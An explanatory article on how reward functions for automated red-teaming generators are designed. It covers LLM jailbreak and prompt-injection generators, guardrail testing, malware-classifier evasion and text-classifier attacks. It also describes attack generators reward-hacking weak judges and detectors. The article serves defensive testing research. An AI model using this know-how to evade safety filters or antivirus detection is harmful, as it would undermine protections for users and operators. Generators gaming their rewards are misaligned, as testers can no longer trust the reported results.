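# Reward design for automated attack generation: balancing success, novelty and size of change

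## How an automated attack generator is trained and rewarded

In red-teaming, the people responsible for a system deliberately attack it to learn how it fails before an outsider does. An image classifier may assign a wrong label, a malware scanner may miss a malicious file, or a chatbot may give a harmful reply. Much of the early red-teaming of language models was manual. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had people attack models of three sizes to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs.

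Human testers are slow and expensive. Automated red-teaming instead uses an attack generator, a model or search procedure that produces inputs meant to make the target (the system under test) fail. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, regard the two approaches as complementary because people bring creativity and a sense of what real users would type, while a generator covers far more cases and adapts to the weaknesses of a particular target. The large laboratories now build such systems for their own models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used an in-house attacker called GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's request. Skye and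 Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe Anthropic's Anvil, which uses Claude to search for ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's models and to design better safeguards.

The attacks a generator learns to find depend on its reward, the score each attack receives during training. If the reward measures only success, finding a second kind of failure does not increase it once the generator can cause one. Designers therefore add terms for novelty and for the size of the change, but these terms conflict with each other.

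### The training loop

The idea of training one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). A generator wrote questions, the target (a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher) answered them, and a judge, here a smaller classifier, estimated how likely each answer was to be offensive. The simplest version did not train the generator. The researchers prompted Gopher for questions one might ask someone, sampled half a million, and found that 3.7 per cent (18,444) drew an offensive reply.

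Sampling of this kind finds only the failures that turn up by chance. Adding reward and update steps turns it into a training loop. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop, built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to test the guardrails (filters on requests and replies) of financial-services chatbots. Each round starts with four attack goals, such as breaking a particular policy, and the generator writes twelve attacks for each. The system sends all 48 to the target. The judge compares each reply with the goal and returns a score between 0 and 1. A low score means the target failed to comply with its policy, and the reward is one minus the score. The system then discards near-duplicates and attempts spoiled by technical faults, updates the generator once on the rest, and uses the updated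 generator in the next round. The reported runs lasted 50 rounds.

In this design, the update step uses only the attacks and their scores, not the target or its replies. This makes the judge easy to exchange (a fixed rule for one goal, a language model for another), but any error in the score passes directly into the generator. The reward can also distinguish more than success and failure. Padmakumar and colleagues used three levels: the lowest for output from which no attack could be extracted, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high one for a success. Under such a scheme, a generator that never succeeds at first can still improve.

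Some generators search for attacks without being trained. They may keep a pool of attacks, vary the ones that score well and drop the rest, or ask a language model to revise an attack based on the target's reply. The update changes the pool instead of the model. The target may also change. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the attacker and training the target, so an attack that worked in one phase may stop working in the next.

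### Policy and KL penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An attack generator's policy is the resulting probability distribution over possible attacks. Training shifts probability from attacks that received low rewards to attacks that received higher ones.

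Left alone, that movement can carry the policy into gibberish that happens to trip the judge, or pile nearly all the probability onto one attack. The usual brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the policy π with a reference π_ref, normally the model from which training began:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) over attacks x drawn from π

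If the starting model would write an attack once in 5,000 tries and the trained policy writes it once in 50, the attack contributes log 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence term D_KL each time it comes up. In the objective from *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), the generator maximises the average of R − β × D_KL, where beta is the weight on the divergence penalty. With beta at 0.02, this attack would lose about 0.09 of a success reward of 1. Actual weights are also small. Liu and colleagues use 0.02, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses 0.005, though both apply the penalty to each token rather than to the attack as a whole.

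Perez and colleagues tried three weights for the KL penalty. They first fine-tuned the generator on questions that had already worked, then trained it by reinforcement learning, with the weights on the KL penalty and the reward term summing to one. At the lowest KL weight, 0.3, more than 40 per cent of the questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the rate of plain sampling. But 78 per cent of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on variations of one hypothetical. At a weight of 0.4, its questions were about as difficult and as diverse as a set written by paid human adversaries. Across plain sampling, prompting with earlier successes, reinforcement learning and the human set, no method beat another on both difficulty and diversity.

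So raising beta increases variety but lowers success, at least in this experiment. Hong and colleagues give a reason not to expect better from it: the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and neither the penalty nor the success reward favors attacks for being new.

### The group-relative advantage

A raw reward is a poor guide to how far the policy should move. Success means little against a goal on which every attack succeeds, and a lot where nearly all fail. Many recent generators therefore train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO draws a group of attempts at the same task and scores each against its peers. The result is the attempt's advantage:

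advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the generator writes eight attacks for one goal, and two succeed. Each success has a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the successful attacks' tokens with a strength proportional to 1.73, and lowers the probability of the failed attacks' tokens with a strength proportional to 0.58. GRPO also clips the update, so an attack earns no further credit once its tokens' probabilities have moved by more than a set ratio (20 per cent in Tava's runs).

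*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by seven instead of eight under the square root would give +1.62 and −0.54. The mix of successes and failures matters more. If only one attack in the group succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65; if six succeed, each gets only +0.58. When nearly all the attacks in a group have the same result, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the advantage of the exception. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this side effect. For an attack generator, this means that a rare success on a goal that attacks seldom achieve has a large effect on the policy.

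If all eight attacks succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case. Such groups are common early in training. In Tava's experiment, which used a yes-or-no reward and groups of sixteen, only 39 per cent of groups provided a learning signal at the start, compared with 89 per cent by the end. Liu and colleagues use graded scores partly because a partial success still separates one attack from another.

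The calculation also doesn't depend on the content of the attacks, so the two successes in the example would each receive +1.73 even if they were near copies of each other.

### Embeddings and cosine distance

To reward difference, the loop needs a measure of it. Counting shared words is one option, but two sentences can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts of similar meaning receive similar lists. Treated as arrows from a common origin, two lists that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity. With invented embeddings of only two numbers each:

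- "The train is late" (3, 4) and "The train has been delayed" (4, 3): similarity 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, distance 0.04.
- "The train is late" (3, 4) and "Bake the bread for an hour" (4, −3): similarity 0 / (5 × 5) = 0, distance 1.

Here 24 is the sum of the products of matching numbers (3 × 4 + 4 × 3), and 5 is the length of each arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and real attacks are much closer together than trains and bread. In Tava's runs, the attacks that an untrained generator wrote for a single harmful request were, on average, between 0.22 and 0.24 apart. A distance that looks small may therefore be ordinary for the texts being compared.

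### Altering an input and writing one from scratch

Attack generators work in two settings, and the size of the change means something different in each.

In the first, the generator starts from a given input, such as an image, a text or a file, and alters it. The original is there to compare with, so perturbation size is well defined: pixels, edits or bytes changed, or meaning lost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, work this way with text. One of their targets is a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and their generator replaces a few tokens to make it answer wrongly. They measure size twice, as the share of tokens changed and as the embedding similarity between the altered text and the original. The reward is a weighted average:

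reward = α × (drop in the target's confidence in the correct label) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the original)

Rewarding similarity has the same effect as penalizing distance. The trained generator cut the classifier's accuracy to about 2 per cent within 20 queries per text. The similarity term affects what that figure means, because an edit that changes whether the sentence really follows also changes the correct answer, and a classifier that changes its answer to match has made no mistake.

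In the second setting, the generator writes the whole attack instead of editing an original. Perez and colleagues chose this setting because earlier work that edited inputs had tended to produce arbitrary or unintelligible text, and they wanted well-formed questions that would represent failures a user might meet. Without an original, designers use proxies for the size of the change. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses two. The first rewards an attack for its embedding similarity to a seed example, which is an ineffective attack that the generator receives with each goal. The second penalizes length, because the team had found that a generator could raise its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary text. They also thought short, simple attacks were more worth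 finding because real people are more likely to stumble on them.

The KL penalty is a third proxy for the size of a change, and the loosest. It penalizes text that is improbable under the starting model, whatever the text is about, so an attack can be long and far from any seed and still receive a small penalty.

These substitutes can also keep attacks varied, which a true size penalty does not do. Beutel and colleagues picked seeds that differed widely from one another, then used a term that held each attack near its own seed so that the attacks would stay varied.

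### The three-term reward

Most of these designs are variations on one formula:

R = w_s × success + w_n × novelty − w_p × size

The weights w_s, w_n and w_p set how much each term counts, and a weight of zero removes a term.

The success term is meant to reward real failures of the target, for the goal in question. The novelty term grows with an attack's distance from the archive of earlier ones and is meant to widen coverage, since a large collection may otherwise contain few distinct attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, with the warning that a bigger collection can contain the same attack many times. The size term keeps a failure meaningful. When the generator alters an input, the term ensures that the original answer is still correct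 for the altered version, and when the generator writes from scratch, the term favours attacks that someone might plausibly send. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, add a requirement on the cost of producing each attack after training, which the formula leaves out, because cost limits how widely the test can be run.

Published rewards fill in the terms differently.

| Work | Success | Novelty | Size, or its stand-in |
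|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | judged probability that the reply is offensive | none | KL penalty |
| Chen and colleagues | drop in confidence in the correct label | none | embedding similarity to the original |
| Hong and colleagues | judged toxicity of the reply | low overlap in wording and meaning with earlier attacks | KL penalty |
| Beutel and colleagues | judged success at the specific goal, with a moderation score where the aim is unsafe content | distance from earlier attempts in the same sequence | closeness to a seed example, and length |

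The attacker's reward in *TriPlay-RL* (2026) is close to the full formula. It includes a score for the target's responses, a penalty for lack of diversity and a semantic term.

How attacks rank depends heavily on the weights. Suppose every term runs from 0 to 1, w_s is 1, and the other two weights are 0.5. A near copy of an old success (novelty 0.05, size 0.1) scores 0.975, a fresh success that needed a larger change (novelty 0.6, size 0.3) scores 1.15, and an original attack that fails (novelty 0.9, size 0.2) scores 0.35. This ranking is roughly the one a tester would choose. If the novelty weight rises to 2, however, the original failure scores 1.7, more than the repeated success at 1.05. Adding the terms lets one make up for the absence of another, which is why Beutel and colleagues multiply their terms and Song and colleagues reward diversity only once an attack has passed a threshold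 of success.

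## Scoring success against the target

Novelty and a small change are worth little in an attack that doesn't work, so the success term has to be right before the other terms matter. A designer can measure success with a yes/no flag, a drop in a score that the target outputs, or a grade from another model. The choice affects how much the generator learns from failed attempts and which scoring errors it can learn to exploit.

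### A yes/no flag

Many antivirus products report only whether a file is malicious, so an outside tester learns one bit per attempt. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained a generator under that restriction in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. The target was a classifier that inspects Windows programs, which use the PE file format, without running them. The generator altered a malicious file one change at a time, choosing from a fixed set of changes meant to leave the program working. It received a reward of 10 if the classifier labelled the file harmless and 0 otherwise. The attempt counted as a failure if the classifier still labelled the file malicious after ten changes.

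The generator was allowed 50,000 changes on each of four collections of malware, and only 1.2 to 4.9 per cent of them produced an evasion. The team then compared the trained generator with one that picked changes at random, using up to 200 new files per collection. The trained generator evaded the classifier on 24, 12, 10 and 19 per cent of the files and the random one on 23, 9, 9 and 18 per cent, a difference of about two to six files per collection. But training reduced the typical number of changes needed in three of the four collections.

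The experiment doesn't show whether the flag caused this weak result, but the team knew that a reward like this, given only at the end of a long sequence, makes it hard for the generator to learn which change led to it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it was one reason the team set the limit of ten changes.

The flag also counted some false successes. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked properly. Malware that no longer runs is harmless, so the classifier's label was arguably correct. Later designs test for this. *MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022) marked an evasion as failed if the changes had broken the file.

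### When nearly every attempt fails

A success flag gives the least information against a strong target. Suppose each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success and the generator writes attacks in groups of 16. The chance that a whole group fails is 0.99 to the power of 16, or 85 per cent, and a failed group provides no learning signal. To get a signal from half of the groups, the generator would have to write 69 attacks in each. Rewards this infrequent are called sparse, and *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) names them as a cause of inefficient exploration in generators that attack chatbots.

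A single success in the group is of limited help because the failures together carry as much weight. Advantages within a group always add up to zero. With one success among sixteen attacks, the success has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. The failures make fifteen attacks less likely but do not show the generator what to write instead. *PISmith* (2026), which trains generators against defences to prompt injection, reports that failures dominate the update in this situation. It multiplies the advantage of each success by a factor that is greatest when successes are rarest and falls to 1 as they become common. The factor has no effect on a group without successes, because every advantage in that group is zero.

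Another remedy is to reward partial progress. Some chatbots have a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. With a success-or-failure flag, a blocked request and a request the model refuses both score zero, although the refused one got past the filter. Liu and colleagues therefore allow an intermediate score for attacks that pass the filter and get a reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a separate score for the attack text itself, based on whether it keeps to its goal, follows its assigned strategy and is coherent, so attacks can score differently even when all of them fail.

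Both teams also start with easier tasks. Liu and colleagues begin with specific goals and introduce vaguer ones as successes accumulate. Bullwinkel and colleagues train on single messages before moving to conversations of up to five turns.

A generator can earn partial rewards without breaking the target. In multi-turn training by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the generator often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack. The team added a rule that sets the text score to zero when the output is formatted like an answer, such as with headings or numbered lists.

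### Rewarding each fall in a detector's score

Some malware classifiers report a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means almost certainly malicious. Quertier and colleagues, at the telecoms company Orange, used this score to reward each change separately:

reward for change t = R, if p_t < φ

reward for change t = p_(t−1) − p_t, otherwise

Here p_t is the score after change t, φ is the threshold below which the classifier labels a file harmless, and R is a fixed bonus for evasion. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would reward a rising score. The order above fits its stated aim of giving more effective changes a larger reward.)

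If three changes take a file's score from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.55, then 0.48, and the threshold is 0.5, they earn 0.05, 0.35 and R. A success flag would have given 0, 0 and R, although the second change lowered the score the most.

Until the file passes, the stepwise rewards add up to the starting score minus the current one. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a generator therefore gains nothing overall by repeatedly raising the score and lowering it again. But a generator that lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.51 earns 0.44 even though the file is still detected. R has to be large enough to make the final step worthwhile, and Quertier and colleagues set it by trial and error.

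The team compared two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each available change and picks the one with the highest estimate. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of the changes across the whole sequence. The Ember classifier outputs a score, so the team could use the stepwise reward against it. A commercial antivirus product returned only a label, so they used a flag as the reward instead.

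| Generator | Ember, stepwise reward | Commercial antivirus, yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 67% | 30% |
| REINFORCE | 80% | 70% |
| Random changes | 25% | 50% |

With the flag, DQN did worse than chance. Quertier and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment: only the last change before an evasion received a reward, so DQN learned to repeat the change that most often came last, even if an earlier one had caused the evasion. REINFORCE did much better with the same flag, so the learning algorithm matters as well as the reward. The two columns also differ in target and test size, with 500 files for Ember and only 50 for the antivirus product.

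The stepwise reward did not make DQN vary its changes, either. DQN used only one kind of change on the Ember test files, because exploiting one weakness lowered the score more reliably than anything else.

### Three ways to score a fall in confidence

A text classifier's confidence in the correct label can serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of this reward. If C is the confidence before the attack and C′ the confidence after it, variant A is the plain fall, C − C′. Variant B passes the fall through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that limits extreme values. Variant C multiplies the fall by C, so that the same fall earns more on a text the classifier was sure about. Applied to four invented cases, they give:

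| Confidence before and after | A: plain fall | B: sigmoid | C: weighted by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 to 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 to 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 to 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.12 |

Variant C steers the generator towards the hardest texts. Variant B still gives a reward of 0.50 to an edit with no effect, and only slightly less to one that makes the classifier more confident. Chen and colleagues multiply the update by the raw reward without subtracting an average, so under B every sampled edit becomes more probable, including the useless ones. The constant part of the reward cancels out over many samples, but it makes each update noisier. A group-relative advantage would remove it.

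The choice of variant made no clear difference. The team ran 99 configurations, combining the three variants with eleven weights on similarity to the original and three limits on the number of edits. After the attack, the share of cases still rated safe ranged from 64 to 80 per cent, with an average of 71. No variant consistently did best. The test used only 50 prompts, so each prompt moves a result by two percentage points, and a moderate difference between variants could have gone unnoticed. The team kept variant A for its simplicity.

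Access to confidence scores seems to greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. On pairs of sentences, the generator needed 13 to 16 queries per text on average. Published attacks that use only the label had budgets of 1,000 queries, though Chen and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Much of the benefit comes from the search at attack time, which uses the confidence scores to decide which words to replace and which replacements to keep. On one of the three test sets, an untrained generator with the same search left the classifier correct on 5.7 per cent of texts, and training reduced this only to 2.0 per cent.

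### Grades from a model

A chatbot's reply doesn't come with a confidence score for a correct label, so designers often have another language model grade it. Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to score whether a reply addresses the goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. They multiply the scores, so a detailed reply on the wrong subject gets close to zero. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the compliance score falls below 0.25, but they train on the full range of scores.

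A judge's grades can distinguish between failed attacks, but some of the differences in grade are noise. Suppose all twelve attacks in a group fail, and the judge gives them rewards averaging 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An attack that receives 0.07 has an advantage of +2, which is as large as the advantage of many successful attacks. Liu and colleagues reduce this effect by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which cuts the advantage in this example to 0.18. They also discard groups whose rewards barely vary.

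A judge can also be wrong about what happened. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 breaks credited by their judge, the language model Opus 4.8, where the judge's explanation suggested that the chatbot had done something undesirable but unrelated to the goal. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that all 274 were false. A different model, Jev, rejected 223 of them. These cases show that a generator can collect reward for a goal it never reached, but they don't show how common such errors are, because the team selected suspicious cases.

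The same team found a simpler loophole in tests of a detector for personal information. The generator had to write a text containing a given detail, such as a phone number, without the detector finding it. If the generator left the detail out, the detector found nothing and the attempt looked like an evasion. The reward now gives no credit unless the text contains the exact detail.

### A rubric for each goal

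General safety classifiers detect only some kinds of failure. They may detect insults and threats but not, for example, code that depends on nonexistent software packages. Padmakumar and colleagues, at Nvidia, wanted a generator that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including goals for which no detector was available during training. They used a large language model to turn each goal into a rubric of five yes/no questions about the target's reply, worded so that "yes" means the attack achieved its goal. A judge model used the rubric to decide whether each attack had succeeded.

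They tried both a fixed small model and the target itself as the judge of the target's replies, and the target generally worked better. The reward was −0.2 for no usable attack, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a success. In earlier experiments, rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 had performed about the same. That is unsurprising, because under GRPO only the ratio of the gaps between adjacent reward levels matters, and it is 5 to 1 in the first scheme and 4 to 1 in the second.

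The team tested the generator on new goals with different detectors to check that it hadn't merely learned to satisfy the rubrics. The detectors came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and mostly search a reply for fixed patterns. On the training goals, scored by rubric, training raised the best generator's success rate from 34 to 85 per cent, a gain of 51 points. On the new goals, scored by garak, the rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent, a gain of 8 points. Because the goals and the detectors changed together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the smaller gain.

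For certain goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the instructions expanded from the goal no longer matched what the detector checked for. The detectors also made mistakes. The malware detector missed code in languages it had no patterns for, and sometimes counted a reply as a success when the target had refused the actual request and supplied related code instead.

The researchers had first tried a simpler approach, training on one goal at a time with the garak detector as the reward. This produced less complex attacks and more reward hacking, in which a generator raises its reward without causing the failure the reward is supposed to measure. For example, the malware detector checked only whether a reply contained code, because no simple rule can decide whether a program is malicious. The generator learned that a vague request for a security-related script was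 enough to earn the reward. In other cases it copied the example in its own instructions.

With rubrics and many goals, the generator wrote longer attacks that used role-play and specific instructions, and the team found no significant reward hacking. A vague request that satisfies one detector is less likely to satisfy rubrics written for fifteen different goals. However, this comparison is based on reading samples of the output, and the two set-ups differed in their instructions, number of goals and source of reward. It therefore supports the combination of changes but doesn't show that rubrics are harder to exploit than detectors in general.

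### Success on one target and on others

Even an accurate success score describes only the target that produced it. The clearest warning comes from an older malware study, *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023). Kozák and colleagues checked validity more carefully than Anderson and colleagues had, testing every kind of change on 100 harmless programs to see whether the programs still behaved as before. One kind of change in Anderson and colleagues' software preserved the behaviour of only 4 of the 100. Kozák and colleagues then trained a generator against a classifier built from decision trees, using only the classifier's label.

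The best version evaded the classifier 90.38 per cent of the time on the files used to choose its settings. On new files, this fell to 53.84 per cent, still well above the 36.88 per cent for random changes. The team then submitted the altered files to detectors not used in training: the neural network MalConv and eight commercial antivirus engines. For comparison, they included MAB-Malware, another trained generator aimed at the same decision-tree classifier.

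| Generator | Classifier used in training | MalConv | Average of eight antivirus engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |
| Kozák and colleagues' trained generator | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| Random changes | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

The order reverses in the last column. Random changes beat both trained generators on each of the eight engines. One engine was unusually easy to fool, but the random average would still be above 8 per cent without it. A tester who looked only at the first column would have discarded the method that worked best against real products.

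The journal version, *Creating valid adversarial examples of malware* (2024), suggests that the two machine-learning classifiers are vulnerable to particular changes, while commercial engines rely on a broader set of features. If so, a trained generator would specialise in changes that the engines largely ignore, and random changes would be more likely to include one that affects detection. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but Anderson and colleagues had seen a similar result five years earlier. When they submitted altered files from their largest collection to 65 antivirus engines, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 54 to 26 with the trained generator and to 16 with random changes. The two methods gave similar results on the other three collections.

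The measured success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the target. Chen and colleagues trained their chatbot attacks against Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, without querying any chatbot during training. When Llama Guard also judged the replies, 88.5 per cent of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded, compared with 58 per cent when OpenAI's moderation service was the judge. On GPT-5.4-mini, however, Llama Guard gave the lower rate, 7.4 per cent compared with 16 per cent.

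Some attacks carry over to new targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a generator against GPT-4.1 and then tested it on three chatbots it had not been trained against. In conversations of up to five turns, it succeeded on 82 to 93 per cent of goals, about the same as on GPT-4.1. Single messages succeeded 61 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent on GPT-4.1. These attacks may have transferred better than Kozák and colleagues' malware partly because the generator adjusts each message to the target's replies, whereas the malware files were fixed before the antivirus engines scanned them. But single messages allow no such adjustment, so a likelier reason is that chatbots resemble one another in how they work and how developers train them to refuse, while a commercial antivirus engine may have little in common with a single decision-tree classifier. If so, transfer depends on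 how similar the targets are, which a success term computed on one target does not measure.

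## Penalising the size of the change

A generator could make an image classifier change its answer by swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. This would raise the success score even though the classifier was right. A penalty on perturbation size discourages this by favouring changes that keep the input's meaning or function intact.

A small change also helps testers locate the weakness. If a scanner misses a file after one alteration, they know what to fix, but after forty, any of the alterations may be responsible.

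The size of the change also affects whether a failure could occur in use. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many domains testers can almost always force a failure. For example, they can make an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane when it is too late for anyone to avoid a collision. A collision that needs only a little sensor noise is more useful to know about.

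### Distance in images

The size charge has a clear early form in research on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked how little they had to change an image to make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label. The smallest change they found put an upper bound on the network's robustness, since a better attack might need even less. For an image x, they looked for the change δ that minimises

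D(x, x + δ) + c × f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. D is the distance between the two images. The attack loss f falls as the network moves towards the wrong label and reaches zero when the network gives that label. The constant c sets how much the attack counts relative to the distance.

Carlini and Wagner built attacks for three distances: the number of pixels changed, the largest change to any one pixel, and the ordinary straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change slightly. They noted that none of these is a perfect measure of what people perceive.

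The constant c is the inverse of the penalty weight w_p in the three-term reward, so doubling c halves that weight. On images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the images more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest working c separately for each image, trying 20 values and running 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting change was within 5 per cent of the smallest they could get with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

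The effort produced attacks that succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. But the new attacks needed access to the network's internals and a separate optimisation for each image, whereas a trained generator usually has one reward, with one weight, for all its inputs.

### Edits, wording and meaning in text

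Text has no equivalent to slightly altering a pixel. Inserting "not" changes one word and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. Designers can count edits or score similarity, either in spelling and wording (lexical similarity) or in meaning (semantic similarity), but each measure misses something that another detects.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, used both kinds of similarity:

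reward = 1 × attack + 0.5 × semantic similarity + 0.25 × lexical similarity

The attack term is one minus the target's probability for the correct label. Lexical similarity is measured by a network trained to approximate the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Nicknames and abbreviations are given an allowance because they can differ in most of their letters and still be interchangeable. Another network scores whether the two texts match in meaning.

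The attacks reduced the accuracy of a film-review classifier from 90 to 18.5 per cent. Three human raters judged each of 100 successful attacks. Of their labels, 94.6 per cent matched the correct label of the original text, but they rated the altered texts' similarity to the originals at only 1.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. Vijayaraghavan and Roy compared different weights only by reading sample outputs, so they did not measure how much the success rate falls for a given gain in similarity.

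Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, made similarity a condition of the reward. They trained a paraphrasing model and rewarded it for the fall in the target classifier's confidence, but the reward was zero if the paraphrase failed any of several tests. One model had to put the probability that the paraphrase contradicted the original below 0.2, the embeddings of the two texts needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and another model had to classify the paraphrase as linguistically acceptable.

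Despite these tests, the generator learned to write very short sentences and to soften a text by adding a contrast phrase at the start or end. The team responded by limiting the change in length and banning these added phrases.

With 48 attempts per text and the best method of generating them, training raised the success rate from 14.5 to 85.5 per cent on film reviews and from 11.3 to 88.1 per cent on financial news. But in a small human check on the financial news, only 59 per cent of the trained generator's attacks kept the original text's correct label. For the rest, the classifier's new answer may have been correct. The strongest conventional attack in the comparison did no better, at 50 per cent, even though it had to pass the same tests.

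The gap between 94.6 and 59 per cent doesn't show that a weighted sum preserves labels better than a set of conditions, because the two teams used different texts, raters and instructions. Roth and colleagues warn that such rates vary widely for these reasons.

### The weight alpha in RL-ATTACK

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off directly by varying α, the weight on the fall in confidence, which leaves 1 − α for similarity. If size is one minus similarity, a given α amounts to a penalty weight of

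w_p = (1 − α) / α

When α is 0.9, the size penalty is small, with a weight of 0.11. The weight rises to 1 when α is 0.5 and to 1.5 when α is 0.4. The penalty disappears when α is 1, and the generator gets no reward for attacking when α is 0.

Across their 99 configurations, α ranged from 0 to 1, and no value consistently produced more unsafe replies. The standard deviation of the results was 3.5 percentage points, equivalent to less than two of the 50 test prompts.

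It would be surprising if α made no difference, since the range includes a reward that ignores success altogether. The set-up may have hidden the effect. The search at attack time favours replacements that lower the target's confidence, regardless of how the reward trained the generator. The experiment also capped the number of edits at three, five or ten, which left less for the similarity term to control. The test measured no trade-off, but it was too small and too constrained to reveal one.

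Chen and colleagues set α to 1 for their main results, which switches off the similarity term, and relied on the cap of three edits. The altered chatbot prompts still had a similarity of 0.96 to 0.99 to the originals. On the much shorter texts of the sentence-pair task, similarity was only 0.65 to 0.73, although the generator had changed 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens. A cap on edits therefore doesn't guarantee a particular level of similarity in meaning.

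### Charging for bytes or trimming afterwards

In program files, the size of a change is less closely related to the harm it does to the original. Altering one byte can stop a program from running, while a large addition may leave its behaviour unchanged. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, note that users are unlikely to notice even big changes to malware that behaves as before, and that earlier attacks without access to the classifier's internals often ignored size for this reason. They still give three reasons to keep changes small: doing so shows which changes are worth trying on other files, reveals which features the scanner relied on, and lowers the risk of breaking the program.

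That risk grows with each change. In their tests, a single change left a program's behaviour intact in 217 of 225 cases, or 96.4 per cent. If the risks are independent, two changes would preserve the behaviour 93 per cent of the time, and ten changes 70 per cent.

A search can limit the size of a change by penalising larger ones. Demetrio and colleagues (2020) added the amount of inserted content to the scanner's confidence score, and their search kept the files with the lowest total.

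MAB-Malware instead lets the generator make changes freely and trims them afterwards. It treats the choice of changes as a multi-armed bandit (MAB) problem, in which each kind of change, together with any content it inserts, is an option with an unknown chance of success. The generator favours options that have worked before but still tries uncertain ones. When a file evades the target, the system leaves out one change at a time and tests the file again. It discards the change if the file still evades, and otherwise tries a smaller version of it. Only the changes that remain receive credit.

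In most cases, one or two changes were enough. A reward for the whole sequence would also have credited the redundant changes, which is the credit-assignment problem Anderson and colleagues faced with their success flag. Song and colleagues found that their generator clearly outperformed random selection from the same set of changes when tested against two machine-learning classifiers. But the generator also reused content that had worked before, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of trimming.

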